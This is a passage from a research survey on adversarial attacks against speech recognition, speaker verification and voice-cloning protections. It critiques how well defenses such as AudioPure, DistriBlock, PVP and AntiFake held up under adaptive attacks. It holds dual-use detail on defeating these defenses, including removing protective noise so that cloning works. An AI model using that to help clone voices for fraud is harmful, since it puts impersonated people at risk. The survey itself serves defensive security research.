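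Weak attacks also did not show which designs were better. GDMP steers its reverse process to keep the result similar to the input, which was meant to improve the defense. Under BPDA, a version without steering and two versions with different kinds of steering all scored between 74 and 76 percent. Under the surrogate attack, steering made the defense weaker. The version without it scored 38 percent, and the other two scored 24 and 7 percent.

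*DiffBreak* (Kassis et al., 2025) changed both the gradients and the kind of perturbation. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) report in *TARO* that *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency perturbations, which are designed to be hard for people to notice, can make standard diffusion purification collapse. One likely reason is that diffusion noise destroys fine detail first, so smooth changes across a large part of an image survive better. Smooth changes to an audio spectrum might survive for the same reason, but that is only an inference from images.

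All three studies attacked image classifiers. If AudioPure's accuracy fell by even half as much as DiffPure's did in Lee and Kim's test, its lead over adversarial training would disappear. The drop might be smaller, because numerical errors build up less over AudioPure's three steps. But Kang and colleagues found that purifiers with short diffusion processes are easier to attack, since their gradients are easier to compute.

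### Attacking AudioPure in speaker verification

In July 2026, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AudioPure against a new end-to-end attack in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, though on a different task. They first asked which half of the process protects the model. Their speaker verification system had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.25 percent on 4,000 unattacked trials. An attack on the undefended system raised the EER to 69.35 percent, meaning it accepted most impostors and rejected most genuine speakers.

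One step of AudioPure brought the EER on the attacked clips down to 3.85 percent. Adding the noise without the reverse step gave 4.05 percent in about a tenth of the time. Bai and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness comes from the added noise and that the reverse step isn't needed.

They then designed a faster purifier, the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP), which mixes random noise with a pattern that a neural network predicts for each clip. Positive-incentive noise is noise that makes a task easier by reducing uncertainty about the right answer. The network is trained on clean clips and adversarial versions of them, and learns to add noise that keeps the speaker's embedding close to that of the clean clip. PnP-Gaussian only adds this noise, while PnP-Diff also scales the speech and the noise as a diffusion model would. PnP takes 0.014 seconds to process each second of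 audio, compared with 0.050 for AudioPure. However, the adversarial training clips came from attacks on the undefended speaker model, so none of them were designed to overcome the noise PnP adds.

The adaptive test computed gradients through the purifier and the speaker model together. It used 50 steps of a PGD variant with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The table gives EERs, and lower values are better for the defender.

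| Defense | Unattacked clips | Attack that ignores the defense | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Gaussian noise alone | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 2.35% | 5.45% | 20.60% |

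Plain noise worked as well as AudioPure against the attack that ignored the defense, but its equal error rate (EER) was four times AudioPure's under the adaptive attack. The conclusion that noise provides most of the protection therefore holds only for the non-adaptive attack.

The audio quality scores suggest that AudioPure's reverse step may mainly spoil the attacker's gradient, though it may really make the defense more robust. After one step of AudioPure, attacked clips had a PESQ score of 1.442 and a signal-to-distortion ratio of 12.49 dB, compared with 1.437 and 12.42 dB with plain noise. The reverse step seems to have removed almost none of the noise, perhaps because the released diffusion model was trained on short clips of spoken digits. If the two defenses change the audio in nearly the same way, it is hard to see why AudioPure would be four times as robust.

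A simple attack could test this by using BPDA for the reverse step and EOT for the added noise. Bai and colleagues did not report running such an attack or testing AudioPure on the examples that beat plain noise.

The result for plain noise may also be flawed. The examples that produced an EER of 41.60 percent with the noise produced only 2.40 percent without it. A perturbation that works under many different noise draws would normally work without noise too. The attack may have adapted to particular draws that the final test reused, in which case 41.60 percent overstates its success against new noise. Or the speaker model may respond differently to noisy speech.

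The adaptive attack was also short. With no defense, the easiest case, the EER rose from 69 percent at 50 steps to 81 percent at 200, so the attack hadn't converged. The EER is also measured at a threshold chosen after the fact to make the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates equal on the attacked clips. A deployed system has a fixed threshold, so a bank can't work out from an EER of about 10 percent how many impostors it would accept.

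PnP-Diff still looks useful as a faster alternative to AudioPure that affects unattacked clips less. Under adaptive attack, it does about one percentage point better than AudioPure when it uses two steps, and slightly worse when it uses one step.

### Neural codecs and the choice of gradient

Bai and colleagues also tried three neural codecs, which compress audio with trained networks instead of fixed rules, as MP3 does. Under the 50-step attack that did not account for the defense, the codecs resulted in EERs of 9 to 19 percent, well above AudioPure's. The adaptive test did not include the codecs.

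Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran adaptive attacks on neural codecs placed in front of speech recognizers. An encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform. Each codebook after the first encodes the error left by the previous ones.

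Suppose the codec works with single numbers instead of vectors, the encoder outputs 7.3, and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry to that remainder is 2, for a total of 7. An encoder output of 7.4 also gives 7, so the gradient is zero, while an output of 7.6 gives 10 − 2 = 8. More codebooks preserve more of the speech but can also preserve more of the attack.

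Prescott and colleagues tested three codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, with 2 to 32 codebooks where the codec allowed it. All the attacks were untargeted and ran for 100 steps. The first was ordinary PGD, which ignores the codec, and the second was the simplest form of BPDA. The table gives WERs for Whisper base, a small version of the model, with noise limits as fractions of full scale.

| Codec | PGD, limit 0.001 | BPDA, limit 0.005 | BPDA, limit 0.02 |
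|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% | 16.1% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% | 23.2% |

Without a codec, PGD raised Whisper's WER from 5 percent to 38 percent at the lowest of these limits and to 77 percent at the middle one. The neural codecs look very strong under BPDA by comparison, but BPDA failed as an adaptive attack. It did less damage to them than ordinary PGD, which ignores the codec, even though BPDA could use five times as much noise. Prescott and colleagues also saw that BPDA made little progress on its own loss.

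They replaced it with an attack that approximates the quantizer more closely, called SoftVQ-PGD. Instead of choosing the nearest codebook entry, the attack takes a weighted average of all the entries, with weights

wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / τ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / τ)

Here *dⱼ* is the distance to entry *j*, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the average favors the nearest entries. If two entries have squared distances of 1 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives the nearer one 73 percent of the weight, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it more than 99.99 percent. The attack lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1, so the average changes smoothly at first and behaves almost like the real quantizer by the end. The final test always uses the real codec.

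SoftVQ-PGD produced substantially higher WERs than ordinary PGD or BPDA when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. Under ordinary PGD, a moderate number often worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many let the attack through. Under SoftVQ-PGD, that advantage largely disappeared, and more codebooks often helped or made little difference. A defender who had chosen a codec setting using PGD or BPDA would have tuned it against the wrong attack, as happened with GDMP's steering.

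The result supports Chen and colleagues' suspicion that their BPDA attack on older codecs needed a closer approximation. SoftVQ-PGD is probably not the strongest attack either. Prescott and colleagues used the same temperatures for every codec, although the distances between codebook entries can differ a lot between codecs. They also said their results aren't worst-case estimates.

### How thorough the audio attacks were

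The table compares the effort it took to expose the weaknesses of a diffusion purifier in the image studies with the effort made in the audio tests.

| Study | Gradient through the defense | Steps | Draws averaged per step | Examples attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Direct, through a shorter process if necessary | 200 | 20 | 512 images |
| Kang and colleagues | Direct, one step at a time | 100 | 20 | 512 images |
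| Wu and colleagues | Adjoint method | 100 | Varied in a separate test | Not stated |
| Bai and colleagues | Through the whole system | 50 | None reported | 4,000 trials |
| Prescott and colleagues, BPDA | Codec treated as unchanged | 100 | 8 | 500 clips |
| Prescott and colleagues, SoftVQ-PGD | Smoothed quantizer | 100 | None | 500 clips |

Bai and colleagues used about eight times as many examples as either image study, so sample size isn't the main weakness of the audio work. But a large sample only gives a more precise estimate of how well a particular attack does. If they took one draw per step, they computed 50 gradients per trial, compared with 4,000 per image for Lee and Kim. Averaging matters less for the codecs, which process the same clip the same way each time. In the codec study, the extra draws only smoothed out the jumps in the quantizer's output.

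The most informative next test of AudioPure would repeat the spoken-digit experiment with direct gradients, 20 draws per step and at least 200 steps. Until someone runs that test, the claim that the adjoint method inflated AudioPure's 84 percent figure is an inference from experiments on images. The speaker verification result shows only that a fairly weak end-to-end attack raised AudioPure's equal error rate (EER) from 3.85 to 10.40 percent.

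These defenses have also not been fully tested on transcription. Wu and colleagues wrote that AudioPure could also protect speech recognition, but they tested it on digits and keywords, where the attacker needs only one wrong label. Prescott and colleagues attacked full transcription but left targeted attacks to future work. Making a recognizer output a chosen sentence after purification is much harder, as Żelasko and colleagues found with their vocoder. Diffusion models and neural codecs may therefore resist that attack better than they resist any in the table.

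## Detectors based on model uncertainty and numerical precision

Some detectors check whether the model is uncertain about its output. An adversarial clip sounds like one sentence to a listener but makes the model output another, so the model may assign lower confidence to the attacker's words than to natural speech, or its output may change more easily.

### Early uncertainty detectors

*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018) proposes a detector that adds random noise to a clip in steps of 50 sample units until the model's answer changes, and flags the clip if little noise was needed. A version that combined noise in five frequency ranges caught 93.5 percent of adversarial clips, and 91.8 percent of the clips it flagged were adversarial. The test used only one attack, which did not account for the detector,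 on a model that recognized only ten words. Rajaratnam and Kalita warned that an adaptive attack might succeed.

Other detectors add randomness to the model instead. Dropout, normally used only during training, switches off randomly chosen neurons. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) left it on, transcribed each clip 50 times with DeepSpeech, and measured how much the transcripts differed. A classifier trained on these differences was 96.5 percent accurate against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 88.5 percent accurate against an attack that optimized the audio to produce the target phrase both with and without dropout.

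However, that second attack switched off 5 percent of neurons, while the detector switched off 10 percent. Jayashankar and colleagues chose the lower rate because attacks optimized at 10 percent almost never produced the target phrase, which they took as a sign of security. As with the temporal dependency detector, though, these failures may only mean that the attack was poorly optimized, and they did not report using EOT.

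Research on images had already shown that a failed attack can be misleading. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes attacks on a dropout detector for handwritten digits. The first attack on the randomized network failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of its examples. A different approach then fooled the detector 98 percent of the time. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) reports that dropout made image networks harder to attack, but that attacks could still succeed without visibly changing the images.

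*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures of uncertainty on a system that recognizes spoken digits. Entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one output and high when it spreads the probability out, was the most reliable. It reached an AUC of about 0.99 even on an ordinary network with no added randomness, so a detector needs to run the model only once. The attack targeted the recognizer, not the detector.

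### DistriBlock

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, extended this approach to full speech recognition. At each step *t*, a recognizer gives a probability to every token (a character or a piece of a word), and the entropy of that distribution is

H(pₜ) = −Σᵢ pₜ(i) · ln pₜ(i)

With four tokens and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. With 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.28.

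DistriBlock also uses the highest, lowest and median probabilities at each step, and two measures of how much the distribution changes from one step to the next. It summarizes each of its six features over the clip by the mean, median, maximum and minimum, which gives 24 scores. The simplest detector fits a Gaussian distribution to one score on clean clips and flags any clip whose score is improbable under that distribution. Other versions combine several such detectors by vote or feed all 24 scores to a small neural network.

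The test covered seven models and four languages. Using the mean of the median probability, the Gaussian detector averaged an AUC of 0.989 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on clean speech and 0.970 on noisy speech. Mean entropy did about as well. Pizarro and colleagues could not explain why the median worked so well. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms near 1 percent, average accuracy was 91.6 percent. Half the clips were adversarial, so the detector missed roughly one attack in six.

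For the adaptive attack, they added a penalty to the usual loss *L*:

minimize (1 − α) · L(x + δ, t) + α · |s̄ − s(x + δ)|

Here *s* is the detector's score, *s̄* is its average on clean clips, and α is 0.3. The attack started from clips that already produced the target phrase and ran for 1,000 steps, keeping the noise limit fixed for the first 500. The Gaussian detector's accuracy fell to 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

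The adaptive clips were much noisier, so Pizarro and colleagues proposed a second check. It filters out high frequencies and background noise, then compares the transcripts from before and after filtering, much as WaveGuard does. This restored average accuracy to between 88 and 97 percent, depending on the detector. They concluded that an adaptive attack either fails against DistriBlock or adds enough noise for the second check to detect it.

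Results in the paper's appendix contradict this. The table compares the main test's adaptive attack with another that targeted two scores at once and could reduce its noise from the start. It reports noise as segmental SNR.

| Model | Ordinary attack, SNR | Main adaptive attack, SNR | AUC | Two-score attack, SNR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec, German | 20.6 dB | −13.0 dB | 0.255 | 17.6 dB | 0.444 |
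| wav2vec, Mandarin | 22.2 dB | −4.3 dB | 0.375 | 21.9 dB | 0.523 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 31.9 dB | −1.1 dB | 0.285 | 27.6 dB | 0.529 |
| Transformer, English | 27.9 dB | −0.2 dB | 0.250 | 22.8 dB | 0.763 |
| LSTM, Italian | 17.8 dB | −1.5 dB | 0.335 | 16.0 dB | 0.801 |
| LSTM, English | 14.9 dB | 0.2 dB | 0.295 | 14.1 dB | 0.851 |
| LSTM with language model, English | 17.5 dB | 3.2 dB | 0.425 | 17.3 dB | 0.870 |

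For three of the seven models, the two-score attack brought the Gaussian detector close to chance with only 0.3 to 4.4 dB more noise than the ordinary attack. The ensembles or the neural network might have caught more of these clips. Pizarro and colleagues chose the louder attack for the main test because it weakened the detector on every model, but an attacker can use whichever attack works best on the target model.

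The louder attack also moved the detector's scores further than it needed to. Its AUCs are so low that the adversarial clips must have looked more typical than clean speech. The penalty pulls each adversarial clip's score to the clean average, while the scores of clean clips are scattered around it. An attacker only has to get the score within the detector's threshold and could use the remaining steps to make the noise quieter.

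The test of the filter check has a similar gap, because the attack was not designed to evade that check. Jayashankar and colleagues had already optimized adversarial clips through one noise-removal method, and the clips also remained fairly effective against another.

### Comparing transcripts at different precisions

In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues proposed Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), which changes how finely the model rounds numbers. The FP32 format stores a number in 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. BF16 covers a wider range than FP16 but rounds more coarsely. For example, 1.003 becomes about 1.0029 in FP16 and exactly 1 in BF16. These rounding errors rarely affect the transcript of clean speech, but an adversarial clip tuned at one precision may stop working at another.

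PVP can choose a precision at random for each clip, or it can act as a detector by transcribing the clip at all three precisions. The detector calculates the WER between each pair of transcripts and averages the results. If two transcripts agree and the third differs from both by 50 percent, the score is (0 + 50 + 50) / 3, or about 33 percent. Clean clips score close to zero.

Random precision offers limited protection even against an attacker who ignores it. When Pizarro and colleagues attacked a CTC model at FP32, the output still matched the target phrase exactly 61 percent of the time under random precision. About a third of the draws use the attacker's precision, and many of the adversarial clips also worked at FP16. Accuracy on clean speech barely changed for most models, and Pizarro and colleagues described the added robustness as free. But one model trained at FP16 had a WER of 2.9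 percent at that precision and 5.8 percent at BF16.

PVP's detection performance varied widely between models. The table gives AUCs on LibriSpeech for ordinary Carlini–Wagner and psychoacoustic attacks. Each range covers three versions of a model trained at different precisions.

| Model | PVP | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
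| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

PVP took 0.08 seconds per clip, compared with 7.36 for noise flooding, and it needs only the transcripts, whereas DistriBlock needs the full probability distributions. But PVP scored lower than the temporal dependency detector on all the Transformer and Whisper models, and Tramèr and colleagues had beaten that detector on every clip six years earlier.

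### EMPIR, the same idea for images

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) had already tried varying precision to protect image classifiers. In *EMPIR*, they combined one full-precision network with two that used 2 to 4 bits per number, and let the three vote. They argued that low-precision networks resist attacks better and that the full-precision one preserves accuracy on normal images.

The EMPIR paper reported that the defense raised average accuracy under four attacks from 11.6 to 26.8 percent on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Most of the gain came from one attack, against which accuracy rose from 13 to 49 percent. Under PGD, the most damaging of the four, accuracy rose only from 10.7 to 13.6 percent. An attacker will use the attack that works best, so the average makes the defense look stronger than it is.

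The original evaluation also used gradients only from the networks that had voted for the winning class. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the class probabilities of all three networks and ran PGD for 100 steps. This reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent, with a perturbation limit less than a third of the original. They had expected to need a better loss, because fooling two of the three networks is enough to win the vote, but this simple loss worked.

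*2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) soon revived the idea with an image classifier that switches precision at random, on the grounds that attacks made at one precision transfer poorly to another. PVP relies on the same observation. But poor transfer only limits attacks that target one precision, and an attacker can target every precision the model uses. Pizarro and colleagues criticized EMPIR for the memory it needs and the difficulty of combining transcripts of different lengths, but did not mention that it had been broken.

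### The adaptive test of PVP

Pizarro and colleagues did test that attack, and it worked. Much like the attack on EMPIR, it averages over the precisions:

minimize ‖δ‖ + c · (1/3) · Σₚ ℓₚ(x + δ, t)

Here ℓₚ is the loss when the model runs at precision *p*. If all three transcripts match the target phrase, the clip passes the detector because the transcripts agree. This also defeats choosing the precision at random, because the model outputs the attacker's phrase at every available precision.

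They also tested two hybrids of PVP and DistriBlock. The joint-score hybrid combines PVP's score with mean entropy, while the multi-precision hybrid uses the mean entropy at each of the three precisions. Both flag combinations of values that are improbable for clean speech. The adaptive test used 100 clean and 100 adversarial German clips for each of three CTC models, and the table gives the range over those models.

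| Defense | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Segmental SNR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Joint-score hybrid | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Multi-precision hybrid | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

Every attack produced its target phrase exactly. Ordinary attacks on the same models had a segmental SNR of 19 to 20 dB, so evading PVP required only 1 to 2.4 dB more noise. DistriBlock detected the attacks somewhat better, with an AUC of about 0.69, though this may partly reflect a weak attack. The two-score attack from 2023 had reduced the AUC of a DistriBlock detector on another German CTC model to 0.444 with quieter noise. That detector may have used a different score, so the comparison is only suggestive.

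The multi-precision hybrid made the attacker add 16 to 20 dB, or roughly six to nine times the amplitude. This could be a real benefit of combining the scores. If a clean clip has nearly the same entropy at all three precisions, even a small mismatch would be suspicious, so the attacker would have to match all three values closely.

### Whether audible noise is a defense

Pizarro and colleagues acknowledged that an adaptive attacker can get past the hybrids, but argued that people can easily hear the noise this attack adds. Their experiment doesn't show how much noise the attack needs. The adaptive attack ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary one, and stopping the Carlini–Wagner search early can leave the noise louder than necessary. The formula they published for the adaptive attack also has no term for entropy, which makes it hard to judge how well they attacked the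 hybrids. If they used the same penalty as in 2023, it would have added unnecessary noise by pulling scores all the way to the clean average.

The results also don't show which hybrid takes more noise to defeat, because the attack stopped at different points. It reduced the multi-precision hybrid to chance, but it used far less noise on the joint-score hybrid and left its AUC at 0.63. Comparing them would require knowing how each AUC changes as the noise limit rises. The reported figures are also averages over 100 clips, and an attacker could choose the recording that needs the least noise.

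There was no listening test. Noise at a segmental SNR of −0.5 dB is probably audible, but that average doesn't show how it sounds. If speech is 20 dB louder than the noise in half the frames and the other half are pauses at −21 dB, the average is −0.5 dB, even though the words are quite clear.

People may also hear the noise without suspecting an attack. When Pizarro and colleagues added everyday background noise to German recordings in 2023, the average segmental SNR was −2.7 dB, which is noisier than the loudest hybrid result. The recognizer still transcribed these recordings with a WER of 16 percent. A system that rejected audio this noisy would also reject people speaking in noisy places, and the 2026 tests did not measure how often the hybrids flag such speech. The argument from audible noise also assumes that someone is listening, as it did for FraudWhistler.

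## Protective noise against voice cloning

A voice cloning system needs only a few seconds of someone's speech to produce new sentences in that voice. Criminals have used cloned voices to fool bank authentication systems and to trick employees into transferring money. To make cloning harder, people can add protective noise to their recordings before posting them. This noise is an adversarial perturbation aimed at the cloning system. Here the defender adds the perturbation and the attacker tries to remove it, which reverses their roles in the earlier cases.

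### The second-mover problem

Someone who posts a protected recording can't change the copies that others have downloaded, so an attacker can keep one, study the protection tool and wait for better software. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem for photographs by testing Fawkes, a tool with more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey. Both alter photos slightly so that a face recognition model trained on them fails to recognize the person in unaltered ones.

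A company can get around photo-altering tools such as Fawkes and LowKey in two ways. It can run the public tool on photos of other people and train its model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike, which doesn't require knowing how the tool works. It can also wait for a newer face recognition model that the alterations don't fool. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, which was published the following March. LowKey failed against a model built on OpenAI's CLIP, which came out in the same month as LowKey.

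A better tool protects only photos posted after its release. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore expect no arms race, since the company can train on the older photos alone. Users also never see the company's model, so they can't check whether their protection worked. Some may post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

These experiments were on faces, but the order of events is the same for voices. In the earlier cases, the attacker benefited from seeing the defense before designing the perturbation. Here the defender has to design the perturbation first, and it has to work against every purifier and cloning system an attacker might use later. Cloning also happens offline, so an attacker can try many combinations and keep the most convincing result.

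### AttackVC, VoiceGuard and AntiFake

Text-to-speech systems clone a voice by reading out a text, while voice conversion systems change the voice in an existing recording. Both usually rely on a speaker encoder, which turns a reference clip into an embedding much as a speaker recognition system does. Protective noise targets this encoder. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ClearMask*, give the usual objective as

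maximize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every sample

where *E* is the speaker encoder. If the embedding moves far enough, the clone sounds like someone else. In another version, the defender picks a different speaker and pulls the embedding towards that person's voice.

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the three best-known protections. AttackVC, from 2021, introduced the use of protective noise to stop voice conversion systems from copying a speaker. VoiceGuard, from 2023, applies the noise directly to the waveform and uses a model of human hearing to keep it imperceptible. AntiFake, also from 2023, optimizes the noise against several speaker encoders at once, so that it should also work on cloning systems its designers had not seen.

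These methods work better when the user accepts more noise. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) varied the weight that AntiFake gives to audio quality when protecting clips against FreeVC, a voice conversion system. At the strongest setting, a speaker verifier rejected 95 percent of the clones, but the protected recordings had a predicted quality score of only 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. At the gentlest setting, the quality score rose to 3.80, but the verifier rejected only about 3 percent of the clones.

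The evidence that AntiFake works on unseen systems is also mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a verifier rejected at least 99.8 percent of clones from three systems they described as unseen. However, Fan and colleagues count two of those systems, YourTTS and DiffVC, among those AntiFake's encoders cover. For two systems outside that group, they found that a verifier accepted 43 percent of OpenVoice clones and 33 percent of SeedVC clones, even though the attacker had not tried to remove the noise.

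### Purifying protected recordings

De-AntiFake, presented at ICML 2025, was the first systematic test of whether an attacker can remove protective noise before cloning. Fan and colleagues took five sentences from each of 25 LibriSpeech speakers and cloned them with six systems, three for text-to-speech and three for voice conversion. Cloning the unprotected recordings produced 750 clips, and they kept the 739 that fooled at least one of two speaker verifiers.

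They then protected the recordings, purified them and cloned them again. AttackVC and VoiceGuard failed on SeedVC even without purification, so the results for those two defenses cover only five systems. For the others, Fan and colleagues adjusted the noise until the verifiers accepted fewer than 20 percent of the clones. The table gives the share of clones that one of the verifiers accepted. The WaveGuard column shows the result for the best transformation they tried from that defense.

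| Protection | No purification | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Two-stage purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% | 16% | 40% | 66% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 32% | 73% | 75% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 26% | 66% | 72% |

AudioPure alone brought the acceptance rate to 60 percent across all three protections. This diffusion purifier from 2023 was retrained on LibriSpeech but not on protected recordings. The simpler WaveGuard transformation had almost no effect on AntiFake, probably because it also damages the details a cloning system needs to copy a voice.

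The last column shows the purifier that Fan and colleagues designed. Its first stage is essentially AudioPure. Its second stage is another diffusion model, trained on pairs of clean clips and their purified versions to repair the damage from the first stage. It also uses a transcript to identify which speech sound belongs at each moment, although this guidance added only about three percentage points against AntiFake.

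Neither stage was trained on protected speech, so the purifier reached 66 percent without being fitted to AntiFake. An attacker could run AntiFake on other people's recordings and train the purifier on those pairs, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with Fawkes. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest training the purifier on adversarial clips aimed at the attacker's own cloning system. The published figure therefore probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. But the purifier was trained and tested on audiobook recordings from the same collection, though from different speakers, which may have made the task easier than cleaning a noisy social media clip. The purifier still worked in a small test on Russian speech, where the second verifier accepted 98 percent of clones after purification, compared with 21 percent before.

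The second verifier gave similar results in the main test. Its acceptance rate for AntiFake rose from 16 to 76 percent. Fan and colleagues also asked 20 listeners to judge 40 pairs of clips each, comparing the real speaker with clones made from clean, protected and purified recordings. The listeners heard a closer match after purification, and the two-stage purifier did better than the existing ones. Listeners' judgments matter for phone fraud, where the attacker has to convince a person.

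The purifier takes 1.4 seconds to process each second of audio on a single graphics card, about nine times as long as AudioPure. This delay would be a drawback in a voice assistant, but it hardly matters to an attacker preparing a few clips for a scam.

### Can a defender plan for the purifier?

A defender who expects purification can try to design noise that survives it. Here the defender adapts to the attacker, reversing the roles in the adaptive attacks of earlier sections. Fan and colleagues gave the defender full access to the cloning system and the purifier, and concluded that effective protection remained difficult. After adaptive protection and purification, the second verifier still accepted more than 80 percent of the clones.

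Neither of their two adaptive methods had good gradients. The first applied the simplest form of BPDA to the whole purifier, even though the purifier rebuilds the speech in two stages and the second stage takes 30 steps. The second method used the adjoint method from the AudioPure paper, but computed gradients through the first stage only. The noise was therefore never optimized against the second stage, which repairs the speech.

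The vocoder for speaker recognition had looked strong under BPDA, and the image defense DiffPure under adjoint gradients, until better gradients exposed both.

Fan and colleagues also averaged the BPDA gradients over up to 15 random draws and saw little change. They concluded that EOT has only a limited effect here. As in the AudioPure tests, though, averaging can't correct an approximation that points in the wrong direction.

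The test also covered only one cloning system, DiffVC, and one protection, AttackVC, which was the easiest of the three to remove. Fan and colleagues say that exact gradients need too much memory for speech, since a six-second clip has 96,000 samples. But their first stage is as short as AudioPure and already works on one-second pieces, so ordinary backpropagation may well have been feasible there too. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the stronger attacks on image purifiers could be adapted to speech by splitting the audio or using a shorter diffusion process.

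A stronger adaptive test might show that noise can survive this two-stage purifier. That would weaken the claim about the purifier, but it would do little to show that protective noise works in practice. The defender in the test knew which purifier the attacker would use, whereas a real user has to post the recording without knowing. If noise that survives this purifier became common, attackers could switch to another purifier or retrain this one on the new noise.

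### Newer protections and the tests they passed

Other researchers have tried to make protection harder to remove, less intrusive or faster. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeSpeech* that earlier methods protect a recording when an attacker uses it as a reference clip, but not when the attacker trains a cloning model on it. They also argue that these methods change whose voice the clone resembles but leave the speech clear, so a scammer could still use the clone to hide their own identity.

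SafeSpeech protects a recording by adding noise that reduces a voice-cloning model's training error. A model learns by correcting its errors, so if the noise makes the error small from the start, the model has little to learn from the recording. The defender can't know which model the attacker will train, so SafeSpeech optimizes the noise on a substitute model. It focuses on the part of the loss that compares generated and real speech, which most voice-cloning models share. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeSpeech on ten models and reported that it withstood noise removal, data augmentation and adaptive training.

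ClearMask alters the recording without adding noise. It deletes 12 of 1,025 frequency bands, changes the texture of the sound, and adds an echo of at most 30 milliseconds, which listeners hear as part of the original sound. *SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) mixes in audible background sound that suits the recording, such as airport noise. Silence-the-Mimic, Xu's own method, limits the change at each frequency to roughly what a listener won't notice. It generates its noise up to 45 times faster than earlier methods with the same kind of access to the cloning system.

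The table shows how researchers tried to remove these protections, and whether they tuned the removal method to the protection.

| Protection | Removal method | Tuned to the protection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSpeech | DEMUCS, a general denoiser | No | Similarity to the real speaker rose from 0.204 to 0.284 |
| ClearMask | Four WaveGuard transformations | No | Clones still failed verification |
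| ClearMask | Removal of the echo | Partly | Clones still failed verification |
| SceneGuard | MP3 at two bit rates, simple denoising, low-pass filter, down-sampling | No | Similarity fell from 0.937 to between 0.688 and 0.901 |
| Silence-the-Mimic | Quantization, down-sampling, filtering, Mel inversion | No | Rejection went from 98.8% to between 91.2% and 99.6% |

The tests of ClearMask and Silence-the-Mimic mainly use simple transformations. AntiFake had already withstood similar transformations but then failed against diffusion models, so passing these tests doesn't show that the newer methods are any harder to remove. Xu cites De-AntiFake but doesn't test its purifier or AudioPure.

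Silence-the-Mimic was also tested with access to the cloning system. Its 98.8 percent comes from noise optimized on the speaker encoder of FreeVC, which then made the clones. On clones made by the commercial service ElevenLabs, whose encoder was unavailable, a verifier rejected 71.5 percent before any attempt to remove the noise. AntiFake did better against ElevenLabs, at 81.8 percent, but its recordings sounded considerably worse.

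#### ClearMask and the echo

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing an attack tuned to the defense. Their second attacker knew how ClearMask works and tried to undo the echo, using the same speaker encoders as the defense. It failed at every echo length they tried. But this attacker did not try to restore the deleted frequencies or the original texture of the sound. Wang and colleagues argue that knowing about those changes doesn't help an attacker because they are irreversible.

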